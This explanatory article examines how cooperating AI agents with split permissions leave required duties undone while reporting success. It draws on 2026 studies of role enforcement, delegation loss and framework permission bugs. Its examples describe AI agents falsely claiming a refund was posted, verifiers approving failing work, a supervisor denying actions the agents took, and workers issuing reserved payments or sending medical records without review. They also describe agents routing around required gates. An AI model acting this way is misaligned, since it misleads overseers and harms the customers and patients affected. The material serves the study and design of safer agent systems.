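# Duties left undone when permissions are split between cooperating AI agents

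## How planner and worker agents share a job, and how a duty goes undone

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI programs, called agents, that work together on one job. In a common arrangement, one agent, the planner, breaks the job into pieces and sends them to other agents, the workers, which carry them out. Designers often give each agent only part of the access the job needs, so that no single agent can both decide on a sensitive action and take it. This makes the system safer, but it can also leave a piece of the job with an agent that lacks the access to do it. The system may then report the whole job as finished, a failure that can be called silent non-execution.

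### Agents, tools and permissions

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, connected to software through which it can act. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on the security of such systems, describes a loop. The model reads the text so far and proposes an action, then ordinary software, called the execution layer, runs the action and adds the result to the text, and the loop repeats. Each proposal is a tool call, a structured message that names an operation, such as reading a file or transferring funds, and gives the details the operation needs. The model can't carry out the operation itself, so it happens only if other software acts on the request.

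A tool is an operation that the execution layer will run when an agent asks for it. A permission is a rule about which agent may run the operation, and on what. An agent may have one without the other. For example, it may have a tool for the company's ledger but a password that only allows reading, or it may have permission to post payments but no tool that posts them. Either way, it can't post a payment. An agent's capability, meaning what it can actually do in a given run, therefore requires the tool, the permission and whatever access the tool itself needs.

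An agent's role name is a poor guide to what it can do. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured what three coding assistants could do under 13 different settings. One of them, OpenCode, has a planning mode that blocks the normal tool for editing files but leaves the command line open, so an agent labelled as a planner can still change files.

An orchestrating program, written in conventional code, starts each agent, holds the lists of tools and permissions, passes messages along and ends the run. (Many authors use "orchestrator" for the planning agent instead, which often causes confusion.) The planner is a language model that decides what the duties are and which agents get them. A duty is a piece of work that must be done for the job to count as complete.

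### What passes between planner and worker

Planner and worker agents pass little information to each other. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a manual for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes one widely available version of this arrangement. The developer gives each worker a description of when to use it, a set of instructions and, optionally, a list of tools. The planner picks a worker by comparing the task with the descriptions, then sends it a single string of text. Unless the worker is a copy of the planner's own conversation, it sees nothing else of what the planner has read or done. The results of the worker's tool calls stay with the worker, and only its final message goes back to the planner. The planner may then shorten that message in its answer to the user.

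The planner therefore chooses a worker by its description, but the worker's tool list determines what it can do. A developer writes the two separately, so they may not match. The planner also sees only the worker's account of the work, so it never learns what the worker leaves out of its last message. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of AI search, describes a planner that told a worker to fetch economic growth figures from the World Bank's website. The site's policy on automated visitors blocked the page, but the worker did not report this, and the planner kept sending requests that were blocked in the same way. The run ended in wasted effort rather than a false report that the job was done, but a planner that had stopped asking would have had no better information.

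*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that delegating a task means transferring authority and responsibility as well as dividing the work. In the arrangement above, the planner passes on only the text of the task. The worker has the tools its definition gave it, however the planner words the request. The paper also warns that a planner may presume an ability the worker lacks, and that a worker trained to follow instructions may not object. It bases these warnings on studies of human crews and hospital staff, so they describe a plausible mechanism, not a measured rate.

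### Why designers separate the roles

Two of the reasons for splitting permissions are principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, in *Basic Principles of Information Protection*. Least privilege means giving every program and user the smallest set of privileges needed to complete the job, which limits the damage from an accident or error. Separation of privilege means requiring two keys for a sensitive action, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. Different people or programs can then hold the keys, so that no single accident or deception is enough to allow the action. Later writers call the organisational form of this principle "separation of duty", meaning that no one party can complete a sensitive action alone.

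Agents make both principles more pressing, since a stray instruction in an email or a web page can redirect a language model. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over one minor tool in its workflow, gains all of the agent's access, and approves payments without setting off an alarm. The agencies call for strict least privilege and for separate roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". Some systems already separate roles this way. In *L3M* (2026), a design for running agents, the agent that builds a program cannot run it and the agent that runs it cannot change it. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026)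 uses operating-system permissions to keep a planner, a worker and a verifier (an agent that judges the result) out of each other's work.

Least privilege has a second half that is easy to drop, though. The privileges must be enough to complete the job. Chen and colleagues show the difference with three imaginary banks that owe a client compensation. At bank A the case handler has no access to payments. At bank B the handler can pay alone. At bank C the handler can only request a payment and a separate reviewer can only approve it. For each bank, Chen and colleagues list the minimal groups of participants that can bring the payment about, meaning groups from which no member can drop out:

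- bank A: no group at all, written ∅
- bank B: {handler}
- bank C: {handler, reviewer}

Banks A and C both stop the handler from paying alone, so a check for only that would pass both, even though the client never gets the money at bank A. Separating roles properly enlarges the group needed to make the payment, but separating them too much leaves no group that can make it.

Saltzer and Schroeder considered mistakes like the one at bank A and were not worried by them. They wrote that a system that grants access only by explicit permission tends to fail by refusing access, which is safe "since it will be quickly detected". That is reasonable when the person refused wants to get on with the work and will complain. But a worker agent may write its report anyway, and the client, who would complain, is outside the system.

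### A team that corrects a wrong bill

In an invented example, a company has charged a customer $40 twice and gives the complaint to a team of four agents.

| Agent | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Planner | Dispatch duties to the other agents, and nothing else |
| Investigator | Read the ledger and the customer records |
| Clerk | Read the ledger, write draft corrections, send mail |
| Reviewer | Read the ledger, approve corrections |

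The job has five duties: find the wrong charge, draft the correction, approve it, post the refund and notify the customer. Posting the refund means making the ledger entry that returns the money, and no agent on the team can do that. Even a careful designer could have left this gap. Perhaps nobody wanted a language model moving money, or perhaps the old software posted approved corrections automatically and everyone assumed this still happened.

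Suppose the correction has now been approved and the planner turns to the refund. It looks for a suitable worker and finds the clerk, whose description reads "handles billing corrections and customer letters". It sends the clerk one line: post the approved $40 refund to this account. The clerk has no tool for posting. It could say so, and the planner could pass the problem to a person, but the clerk instead makes the nearest call it can and writes another draft correction, labelled "refund, $40". The call succeeds, and the clerk's final message is "I have entered the $40 refund." The planner sees this message but not the tool calls, so it marks the refund as done. Once the other duties are reported done, it tells the manager that the job is complete, although the ledger contains no refund.

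No component malfunctioned. The clerk never requested a forbidden operation, so the access log shows no refusal, and all its calls succeeded, so the error log is empty. The clerk's message was a false success, a claim of completion that the state of the system contradicts. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes the same failure in retail agents, where customers think a problem is fixed but their refunds are never issued. The refund could also have been missed without a false claim. If the clerk had truthfully written "I have drafted the refund", the planner might still have marked the refund as done.

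### What counts as silent non-execution

The refund meets three conditions, and silent non-execution needs all of them:

1. The job required the duty.
2. No agent performed it.
3. The record does not show that it is undone.

The job determines what the agents must do, even if the planner leaves something off its list. The company owes the customer $40 whether or not "post the refund" ever appeared in a plan. The duty is performed only when the required result is achieved. In the bank example, Chen and colleagues count the outcome as reached only when the compensation is in the client's account; requesting and approving the payment are contributions to it. By that standard, the clerk's extra draft does nothing to fulfil the duty.

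The condition about the record is the hardest to pin down. "Record" here means the reports and job statuses that people use to decide whether a job is finished. Suppose the clerk did have a posting tool, but the ledger rejected it. A technical trace might then contain the line "access denied" while the job's status reads "complete". It seems best to count this as silent, since the trace shows a failed call and someone would still have to work out that no later call made up for it. Others may draw the line elsewhere, so anyone who reports such a case should say which record was silent. Zhu (2026), in *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record*, proposes that work is complete only when valid records represent its actual result. This rule would remove much of the doubt, because a missing ledger entry would keep the job open. Zhu has so far tried the design only in a prototype and small tests.

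In dependable computing, Laprie makes the distinction more generally, dividing failures by whether the system signals them. Silent non-execution is an unsignaled failure. Laprie also separates a fault (the cause) from an error (a wrong state inside the system) and a failure (service that departs from what it should be). In the billing team, the missing permission is the fault, the tick beside "refund" is the error, and the failure is a customer who is still $40 short. The tick can be wrong for weeks before anyone outside notices. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) followed one personal-assistant system in daily use and found that people looking at its output caught roughly 70% of its silent failures, while the automated checks showed no problem during most incidents. Work left undone was only one of many kinds of failure in the study.

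A refund can also go wrong in ways other than silent non-execution. If the clerk replies that it has no way to post refunds, that is an open refusal, and the planner or the manager can act on it, although the money is still missing. If the ledger rejects a call and the job stops with a status of "failed", that is a visible error. If an agent posts $4 instead of $40, it has performed the duty badly, and a check on whether a refund exists would pass.

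When an agent does work it has no authority to do, the problem is nearly the reverse. The customer gets the money, but the separation of roles has failed. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of when agents ought to hold back, records an instance of models building alternative routes around a required gate. It also records cases closer to the clerk's, in which agents made no tool call and invented the whole response, or used the wrong tool and presented the result as correct. If an agent invents a response instead of taking an action the job required, and nobody else takes that action, all three conditions hold.

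### Three causes that look alike

The billing team's manager sees a finished job and, some weeks later, an angry customer. At least three mistakes could have caused this.

If the company added a fifth agent, a cashier that can post refunds, and the planner still sent the refund to the clerk, the cause would be misrouting, because the planner chose an agent that couldn't perform the duty when another could. The original team has no cashier, so the cause there is a capability gap. No worker on that team could post the refund, and the best any planner could do is report that the duty is impossible. The planner's message to the clerk may be identical in both cases.

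The planner may also never assign the refund to any worker. It might treat approval as the final step and list only four duties, which the workers then perform and truthfully report. They can hardly report that a request is missing when they never received it. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), which tested teams of specialised agents on company workflows, found that breakdowns in delegation were a major recurring source of failure, and observes that in such a team failing to delegate a task amounts to failing to do it.

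An investigator can tell the causes apart by checking the permissions to see whether any agent could have posted the refund, and the planner's messages to see whether the planner sent the duty to anyone.

| | Some agent can post refunds | No agent can post refunds |
|---|---|---|
| **Planner sent the refund to an agent that cannot post it** | Misrouting | Capability gap |
| **Planner sent the refund to nobody** | Duty never assigned | Duty never assigned, with a capability gap behind it |

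The case in the bottom right corner is the most troublesome. Someone finds that the refund was missing from the plan, adds it, and reruns the job, but the refund goes to the clerk and goes undone again. Mistaking a gap for misrouting similarly wastes effort, because the planner can try every worker in turn and none of them can post anything.

A duty can also fail when the planner has chosen the right worker and the worker has the right tools. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) describes a type of failure in which an agent acts as if it lacks a tool it has and abandons the subtask. A cashier agent that did this would look as if it lacked a capability, but granting it more permissions would change nothing. In one run in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, a worker asked for the text of an article it needed, and the process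 above it ended without supplying it. Neither problem will show up in a list of what each agent may do.

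## Choosing how strictly to separate the roles

Whoever builds the billing team must decide how to keep the clerk from approving its own corrections. The builder can write the limit into the clerk's prompt, the instructions a model reads before it starts work, and still give the clerk access to the approval tool. Alternatively, the builder can withhold the tool, or have the operating system or agent framework refuse the call, so that no prompt can override the limit.

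Both loose and strict separation can fail. Under loose separation, a clerk that holds back only because of its prompt may approve a correction itself when the reviewer is slow to answer, and then nobody has checked the amount. Under strict separation, a clerk that can't approve anything depends on the reviewer receiving the request, and if the request never arrives, the correction stays a draft. Several experiments from 2026 bear on how often each failure happens.

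### The same team with and without enforcement

Kim and colleagues compared the two options in TeamBench, which has 851 task templates, mostly from bug reports on public software projects. A script scores each result by running fixed tests, so the score doesn't depend on any agent's opinion of the work. In the enforced version, each agent runs in its own container, an isolated environment that holds only the files and tools the agent's role needs.

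| | Planner | Worker | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full requirements | Read | No access | Read |
| Short brief | Read | Read | No access |
| Project files | No access | Read and edit | Read |
| Commands and tests | Cannot run | Can run | Cannot run |
| Worker's test logs | No access | Read and write | Read |
| Final verdict | No access | No access | Write |

All three agents can message each other, and they need to because, in 161 of the templates, some critical requirements appear only in the full version, which the worker never sees.

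In the prompt-only version, the roles exist only as instructions, and the agents share tools and message history. Kim and colleagues ran both versions on 25 tasks with models from three companies, about 150 runs each.

| | Prompt only | Enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that passed every test | 42.7% | 40.5% |
| Verifier's attempts to edit the code | 256 | 72 |
| Times the worker did planning | 261 | 416 |
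| Turns that broke a role (average per run) | 6.4% | 6.2% |

The pass rates are statistically indistinguishable, but with so few runs, the true rates could still differ by several points. The 95% confidence intervals are about 35% to 50% for prompts and 32% to 49% for enforcement.

Enforcement mainly changed which agent overstepped its role. The verifier tried to edit the code 3.6 times as often when only a prompt restricted it, and a verifier that rewrites the work is no longer an independent check on it. But the worker did much more planning under enforcement, probably because it had only a brief to go on. Together, these two kinds of overstepping fell only slightly, from 517 events with prompts to 488 with enforcement. A company that cares about independent approval should still prefer the enforced team, because its verifier can't edit the code even if it tries.

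However, the enforced agents lost both their shared tools and their shared message history, and either loss could have affected the results. Kim and colleagues tried to separate the two effects with a third version that enforced permissions but kept the shared history. Some of its runs are missing, mostly because of a quota problem at one model provider. Its pass rate is 48.0% on the remaining runs and 32.7% if the missing runs count as failures, so it is still unclear how much each loss mattered.

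### What gets lost between separate roles

When the planner can read the requirements and only the worker can act on them, the planner has to pass on every requirement in a message. Kim and colleagues measured how many got through by searching 792 runs for critical terms from the requirements. On average, the planner's messages contained 79% of these terms, but the worker's tool calls and their results contained only 24%. Of the critical terms that the planner mentioned, an average of 21% appeared in the worker's activity, and the median was 13%. These are lower bounds, because the measure misses instructions that the worker followed without repeating their wording. Even so, a duty that only the planner has read about is at risk of being left undone.

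The verifier, which can read the full requirements, ought to notice when something is missing. To see whether it does, Kim and colleagues used a larger set of runs in which they mixed models from the three companies across the roles, and compared each verdict with the test results. Of 778 results that failed the tests, verifiers approved 384, or 49.4%. They made the opposite mistake far less often, rejecting only 20 of the 305 results that passed. The approval rate for failing work varied a lot by model:

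- GPT-5.4 Mini: 36%
- Claude Haiku 4.5: 60%
- Gemini-3 Flash: 77%

Another 942 runs ended without a valid verdict because of timeouts, software errors or a verifier that never finished. If each of these counts as a rejection of failing work, the share of failing work approved drops to 22.3%. That lower figure is fair for a system whose orchestrating program keeps a job open until a verdict arrives, since a missing verdict then only delays the job. The higher figure is closer to the truth if the program closes the job anyway, because the verifier then provides no protection.

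Some verifiers approved the work without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the worker's claim of completion. The permissions may have contributed, since a verifier that can't run tests must rely on the worker's logs. Letting the verifier run tests on a separate copy of the project would remove that dependence and keep the roles separate, but the experiment didn't include such a verifier.

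People in the same roles did not do obviously better. In 11 sessions with three-person teams, the human verifier approved the work every time, although it passed only 60% of the fixed checks on average. Participants most often attributed problems to time pressure, and next most often to one role lacking information that another role had. The sample is tiny and most of the tasks were hard, but the sessions suggest that the difficulty comes from dividing the work as well as from the models.

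### When a team beats a single agent

Splitting a job up has costs even when every agent stays in its role, so it matters whether the job needed a team at all. Kim and colleagues ran 155 tasks under five conditions, using Gemini-3 Flash for every role:

1. Solo: one agent with the full requirements and all the tools.
2. Restricted: one agent with the worker's tools and only the brief.
3. Full team: planner, worker and verifier.
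4. No planner: worker and verifier.
5. No verifier: planner and worker.

The restricted agent usually does worse than the solo agent because it lacks the full requirements. A team has the requirements, but in the wrong place, and the question is how much of the loss it can win back by communicating. The "teamwork necessity index" expresses this as a fraction:

(team score − restricted score) ÷ (solo score − restricted score)

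Suppose the restricted agent scores 0.4, the solo agent 0.8 and the team 0.6. The index is then (0.6 − 0.4) ÷ (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.5, so the team has recovered half of the score lost to the missing requirements. A value above 1 means the team beat the solo agent. The index is informative only where the solo agent clearly outscores the restricted one, so Kim and colleagues summarise it only for tasks where the gap exceeds 0.05.

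On average, the full team scored 0.5 points (out of 100) more than the solo agent, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding the planner raised the score by 2.4 points, but removing the verifier also raised it, by 5.5. The difference between the team and the solo agent varied widely across tasks. On the fifth of tasks where the solo agent did worst, the team scored 15.7 points higher, and on the next fifth it scored 8.8 points higher. On the remaining three-fifths, it scored between 6.8 and 10.1 points lower.

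Two of the tasks show how this happens. In one, a project in three programming languages would not build, and only the full requirements named the correct file layout. The restricted agent scored 0.10, and the solo agent scored 0.45 after spending most of its effort on the wrong part. The team scored 1.00 because the planner picked out the layout instruction and the worker followed it. The other task was a small bug in Django, a web framework. The planner and worker scored 0.33 without a verifier but only 0.25 with one, because the verifier asked for an unnecessary safeguard and the worker broke an existing test while adding it.

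Some of this pattern would appear even if teams made no difference. The researchers sorted tasks by the solo agent's score and then compared the team with that same score, so any task on which the solo agent had an unlucky run counts as hard and makes the team look better. The examples make a real effect plausible too. When one agent could do the job well, system builders need a reason other than quality to separate the roles, such as security.

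### When a boundary exists only in words

A verifier that edits code in a test environment does no harm, so TeamBench can't show what harm loose roles do in practice. *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 600 office tasks in fields such as finance, healthcare and law. In each task, the user requests some work and reserves other actions. For example, one user asks the agents to check this week's vendor payments and prepare a batch for approval. The agents must look up the payments, compare them with purchase orders and draft the batch. They must not issue any payment, although the tool for doing so is available. An average task has about four required steps and three reserved actions.

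These tasks involve no attacks on the system or planted misleading text, so an agent that issues the payment does so because that looked like the natural way to finish the job.

Xu and colleagues gave the tasks to a single agent, to networks of two to eight equal peers, and to trees in which supervisors pass work down to workers. These are the averages over five models:

| Arrangement | Tasks with every required step done | Tasks with an unauthorised action |
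|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Peer networks | 86.1% | 0.7% |
| Tree, one level of supervisors | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Tree, two levels | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Tree, three levels | 98.6% | 19.8% |

The trees are much better at completing the work but much worse at stopping where the user asked them to. Adding a third level of supervisors raises completion by half a point and unauthorised actions by eight points, which looks like a very bad tradeoff.

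The likely reason is that a supervisor restates the request in its own words, and the worker sees only the restatement. In 88% of the runs where the user's condition was weakened or lost, this happened at the first handoff. Deeper trees did not lose the condition more often, but they had more workers with tools after it was lost. Deeper trees also have more agents, messages and tool calls, so the experiment can't attribute the effect to depth alone. The number of agents doesn't explain it, though, because networks of eight peers averaged less than 1%.

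In one run, a single empty message was enough to make two agents skip a required review. A clinic's user had asked the agents to prepare a child's immunisation record for a nurse to review before anything went to the school. The top supervisor passed this condition on correctly, but a supervisor below it forwarded an empty message to two workers, and both sent the record to the school. The worker in the other half of the tree received the condition intact and stopped at the draft. The top supervisor's final report stated that nothing had gone to the school. This is the reverse of the billing clerk's false report, since the top supervisor denied something the agents had done, but the manager is equally misinformed.

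The choice of model also matters. Trees made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model, took unauthorised actions in 1.0% of tasks, but the rate rose to 24.9% when Xu and colleagues kept Sol at the top and used the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano for all the agents below. Sol dropped the user's condition in both cases, but Sol workers usually avoided the unauthorised action anyway. Combining a strong planner with cheap workers can save money, but a limit that exists only in a prompt is least reliable in that arrangement.

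### The price of too much restriction

The same experiment also provides the best available measurement of the opposite problem. Xu and colleagues added a program that checks every tool call against a policy before the call runs. The policy has one rule per tool, and each rule sets a scope and a stage. The scope is what the tool may be used on, such as this week's payments. The stage is when it may be used: now, only after the user approves, or never. The program allows a call if it fits the scope and the stage is "now". It denies the call if either the scope or the stage clearly forbids it, and in all other cases it asks the user to confirm.

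The study tested two ways of storing the policy. In the central version, a separate agent derives the policy once from the user's original request, and that policy applies to every call. In the chain version, each supervisor passes the policy down with the work and may narrow it but never widen it, which seems to follow the standard principle of least privilege.

| Across six model configurations | Central policy | Policy passed down the chain |
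|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an unauthorised action | 0.4% to 5.2% | 0% to 0.2% |
| Required calls blocked, worst case | 3.5% | 54.5% |
| Completion lost, worst case | 4.5 points | 36.3 points |

The chain version nearly eliminated unauthorised actions, but in the worst case it also blocked more than half of the calls that the job required. Supervisors had to decide which permissions to withhold before they knew what the work further down the chain would need, and they withheld too many. This left workers with duties they no longer had permission to perform. The billing clerk's situation was similar, but here the agents created the problem themselves through a series of cautious decisions.

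The central policy avoids most of this but lowers completion by an average of 1.6 points. That figure somewhat understates the loss, because the test automatically approved every confirmation request. When Xu and colleagues rescored the runs as if the user had refused every request, unauthorised actions nearly vanished, and completion fell by a further 5.8 points in the worst configuration and by about one point or less in the others.

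A team may even work *because* its agents overstep their roles. *On the Reliability of LLM Orchestration Under Horizontal Knowledge Partitioning* (Osama, Ehab and AbuElkheir, workshop paper, July 2026) tested this with a logic puzzle about who lives in which of four houses. Three agents each held one kind of clue: which facts go together, which houses are next to each other, and which combinations are impossible. A language model planner chose which agent to ask next, and a shared memory tracked the remaining possibilities.

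When the three agents were also language models, the team solved the puzzle, but the agents sometimes ruled out possibilities that their own clues didn't exclude. This happened 4 times with instructions in ordinary English and 12 times with instructions in a logic notation. The three agents were then replaced with conventional logic programs, which can't draw a conclusion their clues don't support. The programs kept to their roles perfectly, but the team got stuck, making progress in only 5 of 31 rounds while the planner kept asking similar questions.

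This is one small puzzle with mostly single runs, so it shows that this can happen but doesn't show how often. Osama and colleagues report that the strict version reached the correct solution once they added checks on the planner's steps, though they give few details. Apparently the planner was the weak point, and agents that overstepped their roles had been making up for its mistakes. TeamBench is some evidence against a general effect, since its pass rate barely changed under enforcement. Still, a developer who tested a team with loose roles shouldn't assume that it will finish the same jobs under tighter permissions.

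### Separation built from explicit grants

When a strict system stops work, it helps if the stoppage is easy to notice. *L3M* is relevant because it separates roles with grants, which are explicit records of what each agent may do. A person writes the first grant. An agent that creates a helper can pass on only authority it holds itself, and no agent can add to its own grant.

The system uses these grants to separate writing, approving and running. In the simplest case, an agent edits a file of build instructions, a person reads and approves it, and the system stores a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's exact contents. The system will run only a file that matches the fingerprint, so if the agent changes even one character afterwards, the approval no longer applies. An attacker who takes over the agent can make it write something harmful, but can't get the system to run it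 without also fooling a person.

Two design details affect whether anyone notices undone work. If an agent requests more authority for a helper than it may give, *L3M* refuses the whole request instead of granting only the permitted part. A partial grant would create a helper with less permission than its parent believes it has, whereas the parent learns of a refusal at once. Similarly, if a build needs a component that nobody fetched while the network was available, the system reports an error in the plan instead of reconnecting to fetch it.

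A third detail works the other way. *L3M* shows a model only the tools that its grant covers. This is safer, since a model can't misuse a tool it doesn't have. But an agent that never attempts a forbidden call leaves no refusal in the log, which is how the billing clerk's failure escaped notice. TeamBench returns a "permission denied" error when an agent tries a tool outside its role, which leaves a trace of the attempt.

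Tight grants can also lower the share of tasks an agent completes. On 37 command-line tasks, each attempted three times, the *L3M* agent solved 41.7% when it had a shell, a tool that can run almost any command, and 27.0% when it had only tools whose effects the system can undo or has limited in advance. The size of the gap is uncertain because it amounts to about fifteen tasks against ten, and the test restricted one agent's tools rather than dividing permissions between agents.

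The developers also tried a middle option, in which the agent kept the shell but a second model with no tools of its own reviewed each command before it ran. The agent then solved 40.5% or 43.2% of the tasks, depending on whether unresolved disagreements ended in approval or rejection. Neither figure differs meaningfully from the result without review, though review required roughly 85% more model calls. Review of this kind is fallible, and *L3M* treats it as an extra layer on top of the grants, but it seems to add computing time without reducing the number of tasks solved.

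### Matching strictness to the action

Prompt-only roles are easy to set up, and an agent with spare capabilities can step in when another fails. But in TeamBench they brought no detectable gain in finished work, and they made the verifier much less independent. They suit actions that are easy to undo, such as reading records and writing drafts. In the billing team, it would hardly matter if the investigator wrote a draft correction meant for the clerk.

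Approving and posting differ from the other actions because a mistake in either one moves money. The results from Xu and colleagues are a good reason not to rely on a sentence in a prompt to prevent such mistakes, especially if cheap models do the work at the bottom of a tree of agents. Enforcing the separation makes sense for these actions, as long as some agent or person still has each capability the job needs.

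For actions that are risky but too varied to assign to one role in advance, checking each call looks like the best compromise. What the calls are checked against seems to matter a good deal. Comparing them with the user's original request reduced completed work only a little, while relying on limits that had passed through several agents reduced it a lot.

It is harder to say how strictness affects silent non-execution, because none of these studies measures it directly. The closest figure comes from TeamBench, where verifiers approved 49.4% of failing work, but failing work includes duties performed badly as well as duties that nobody performed. Xu and colleagues count required steps left undone, but not whether the final report disclosed the omissions. The logic puzzle stalled visibly, and the *L3M* tests recorded only whether each task passed. A direct test would run the same jobs with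 loose and strict permissions, find the duties that nobody performed, and check whether the job's record showed each one as open.

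## Granting workers the permissions their duties need

The company behind the billing team can close its gap by adding a cashier that can post refunds. Someone writes a definition for the cashier that lists the posting tool, and the planner stays without it. The definition alone doesn't determine what the cashier can do, because the agent framework (the software that starts the agents) combines it with the planner's own permissions, the user's settings and any approvals a person gives during the run. In some coding agents, this step has gone wrong and workers have started without tools listed in their definitions.

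### How a framework works out a worker's permissions

Willison (2026), in *16th March 2026*, notes that coding agents now widely support dividing work between a main agent and workers, so they are a good place to look for permission faults. These products call a worker a subagent, or a teammate if it runs in its own full session.

Workers get some permissions from their parent, the agent that starts them. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each built-in worker inherits the parent's permission rules, according to *Create custom subagents*. Teammates start in the lead agent's permission mode, a setting that controls which actions need approval. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* adds that a user can change a teammate's mode after it starts but can't choose it beforehand. If the lead runs with permission checks switched off, all its teammates do too.

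Other permissions come from a list in the worker's definition. A worker defined with the line "tools: Read, Grep, Glob" can read and search files but can't change them. If the developer leaves the line out, the worker "inherits every tool available to subagents", according to the Anthropic manual quoted in Kelly's *Subagent Permissions Are Inherited by Default*. So a cashier with no list might be able to approve corrections as well as post refunds, and one with an incomplete list might be able to do neither.

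Claude Code doesn't always apply the whole definition. Suppose the posting tool comes from an MCP server (a program that gives agents outside tools through the Model Context Protocol), and only the cashier's definition names that server. Claude Code connects the cashier to the server if it runs as a teammate in its own window pane. But by default the cashier runs inside the lead's terminal, where Claude Code ignores that part of the definition, so the cashier can't post anything. Claude Code also ignores that part, for security reasons, when the definition comes from a plugin. And if two definition files in the same directory have the same name, Claude Code loads only one, and which one depends on the file system, so the cashier could start with another agent's tool list.

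Workers get their remaining permissions through approvals during the run. When a Claude Code teammate needs permission, the request appears in the lead's session for a person to answer. On several Anthropic plans, a classifier (a program that sorts requests automatically) makes most of these decisions instead. Another agent can't consent on the user's behalf.

Plan approval works differently. When a teammate that starts in planning mode sends its finished plan to the lead, Claude Code approves the plan immediately, without the lead reviewing it, so the name is misleading. The teammate's later edits still need the usual permissions. CodeBuddy's *Agent Teams*, the manual for a similar coding agent on the WorkBuddy website, describes a lead that reads the plan and can send it back with comments. A company that relied on this step for a second opinion would have lost it by moving from CodeBuddy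 to Claude Code, even though the step has the same name.

These sources can contradict each other, so a framework needs a rule for which one wins. CodeBuddy uses the first of these that exists:

1. the mode named in the call that starts the worker
2. a command-line option for the session
3. an environment variable
4. a settings file
5. the lead's own mode

OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, instead puts the rules into one list and applies the last rule that matches, so the outcome depends on the order in which OpenCode assembles the list.

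### When the planner's limits reach its workers

Anthropic introduced agent teams on 5 February 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Some lead agents did the work themselves instead of waiting for their teammates. Claude Fast's *Claude Code Agent Teams*, a third-party guide, recommended delegate mode to stop this. The mode, turned on by pressing Shift+Tab, limited the lead to starting, messaging and shutting down teammates and managing the task list. The teammates were supposed to keep their normal tools and do everything else.

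However, teammates started after the lead switched to delegate mode took on the lead's limits, according to a "known bug" note in a guide from Majestic Labs, which publishes Claude Code plugins. They could not read, write, edit or search files, or run commands, so they could do almost no programming work. The note's workaround is to start every teammate before switching the lead. This fits the rule that teammates copy the lead's permission mode when they start, if delegate mode was one of those modes.

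This evidence is second-hand. The note doesn't mention an error message, and Anthropic's release notes from the launch to mid-March 2026 don't mention delegate mode or a fix. Anthropic's October 2026 manual page on agent teams doesn't describe the mode either. Its remedy for a lead that starts doing the work is to tell the lead to wait, so the planner is now limited only by an instruction in a prompt, at least according to that manual.

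CodeBuddy also has a delegate mode, but according to its manual the restrictions apply only to the lead. Workers get full tool access by default "because they need full capabilities to perform actual work". (A list of limitations on the same page states that all members inherit the lead's mode, without mentioning this exception.) Giving workers full access avoids the gap but makes delegate mode a weak safeguard. The call that starts a worker can set the worker's permission mode, and one mode bypasses permission checks. A lead that can't edit a file may therefore be able to start a worker that edits it with fewer checks than usual.

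OpenCode has had both problems in turn. Its plan mode stops the main agent from editing files, so that a user can consider a plan before anything changes. Originally, the main agent could still start a worker that edited the files. The developers fixed this by making workers inherit all the main agent's refusals. That turned out to be too many, so a second fix limited the inheritance to refusals about editing.

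OrShmuel22 (2026), in *fix(task): subagent explicit edit:allow overrides parent edit:deny*, describes a remaining bug in OpenCode. A developer sets up an orchestrator that can't edit and an editor that can, which is ordinary role separation. When the orchestrator starts the editor, OpenCode takes "edit: allow" from the editor's definition and then adds "edit: deny" from the orchestrator. The last matching rule wins, so the editor can't edit. OrShmuel22 proposed dropping the parent agent's "edit: deny" rule whenever the worker's own definition allows editing.

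| A planner that can't edit starts a worker | Worker's definition has no rule on editing | Worker's definition allows editing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fixes | Worker can edit | Worker can edit |
| After the two merged fixes | Worker can't edit | Worker can't edit |
| Under OrShmuel22's proposal | Worker can't edit | Worker can edit |

OpenCode removes the edit tool from the worker's list, so the log may not contain a refused call, as with the billing clerk. OrShmuel22 opened the proposal on 15 May 2026 and named six users the fault was blocking. No maintainer had reviewed it six days later.

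On a planner, "edit: deny" can mean that nobody should edit anything yet, as in plan mode, or that this agent should leave the editing to others, as on an orchestrator. OpenCode stores the same rule in both cases, so the rule doesn't show which one the developer meant. OrShmuel22 proposes guessing from the worker's definition. That is probably right for most teams, but a planner in plan mode could again change files by starting a custom worker whose definition allows editing. A developer can prevent that with OpenCode's "task" permission, which hides chosen workers from a planner, according to the third-party guide Learn OpenCode.

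The billing team's rule is ambiguous in the same way. "The planner must not post refunds" should apply only to the planner, but a framework that passes refusals down will also apply it to every agent the planner starts.

### When a worker can see a tool but can't use it

OpenCode workers have also had the opposite problem with tools from MCP servers. The tools appeared in the worker's list, but OpenCode refused the calls. ollikurki (2026), in *fix(opencode): inherit MCP tool allow permissions in subagent sessions*, traced this to the function that determines a worker's permissions, which passed on the parent's denials and rules about outside directories but none of the permissions that MCP tools require. A parent could therefore test a tool successfully, send a worker to use it, and get nothing back.

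This fault does produce an error in the worker's session, but the error may never reach a planner that receives only the worker's final message, as in Anthropic's design. The OpenCode patch, dated 1 June 2026, copies the missing permissions to the worker and recognises the relevant tools by the underscore in their names. Recognising tools this way seems a little fragile, and the patch alone doesn't show that any release includes the fix.

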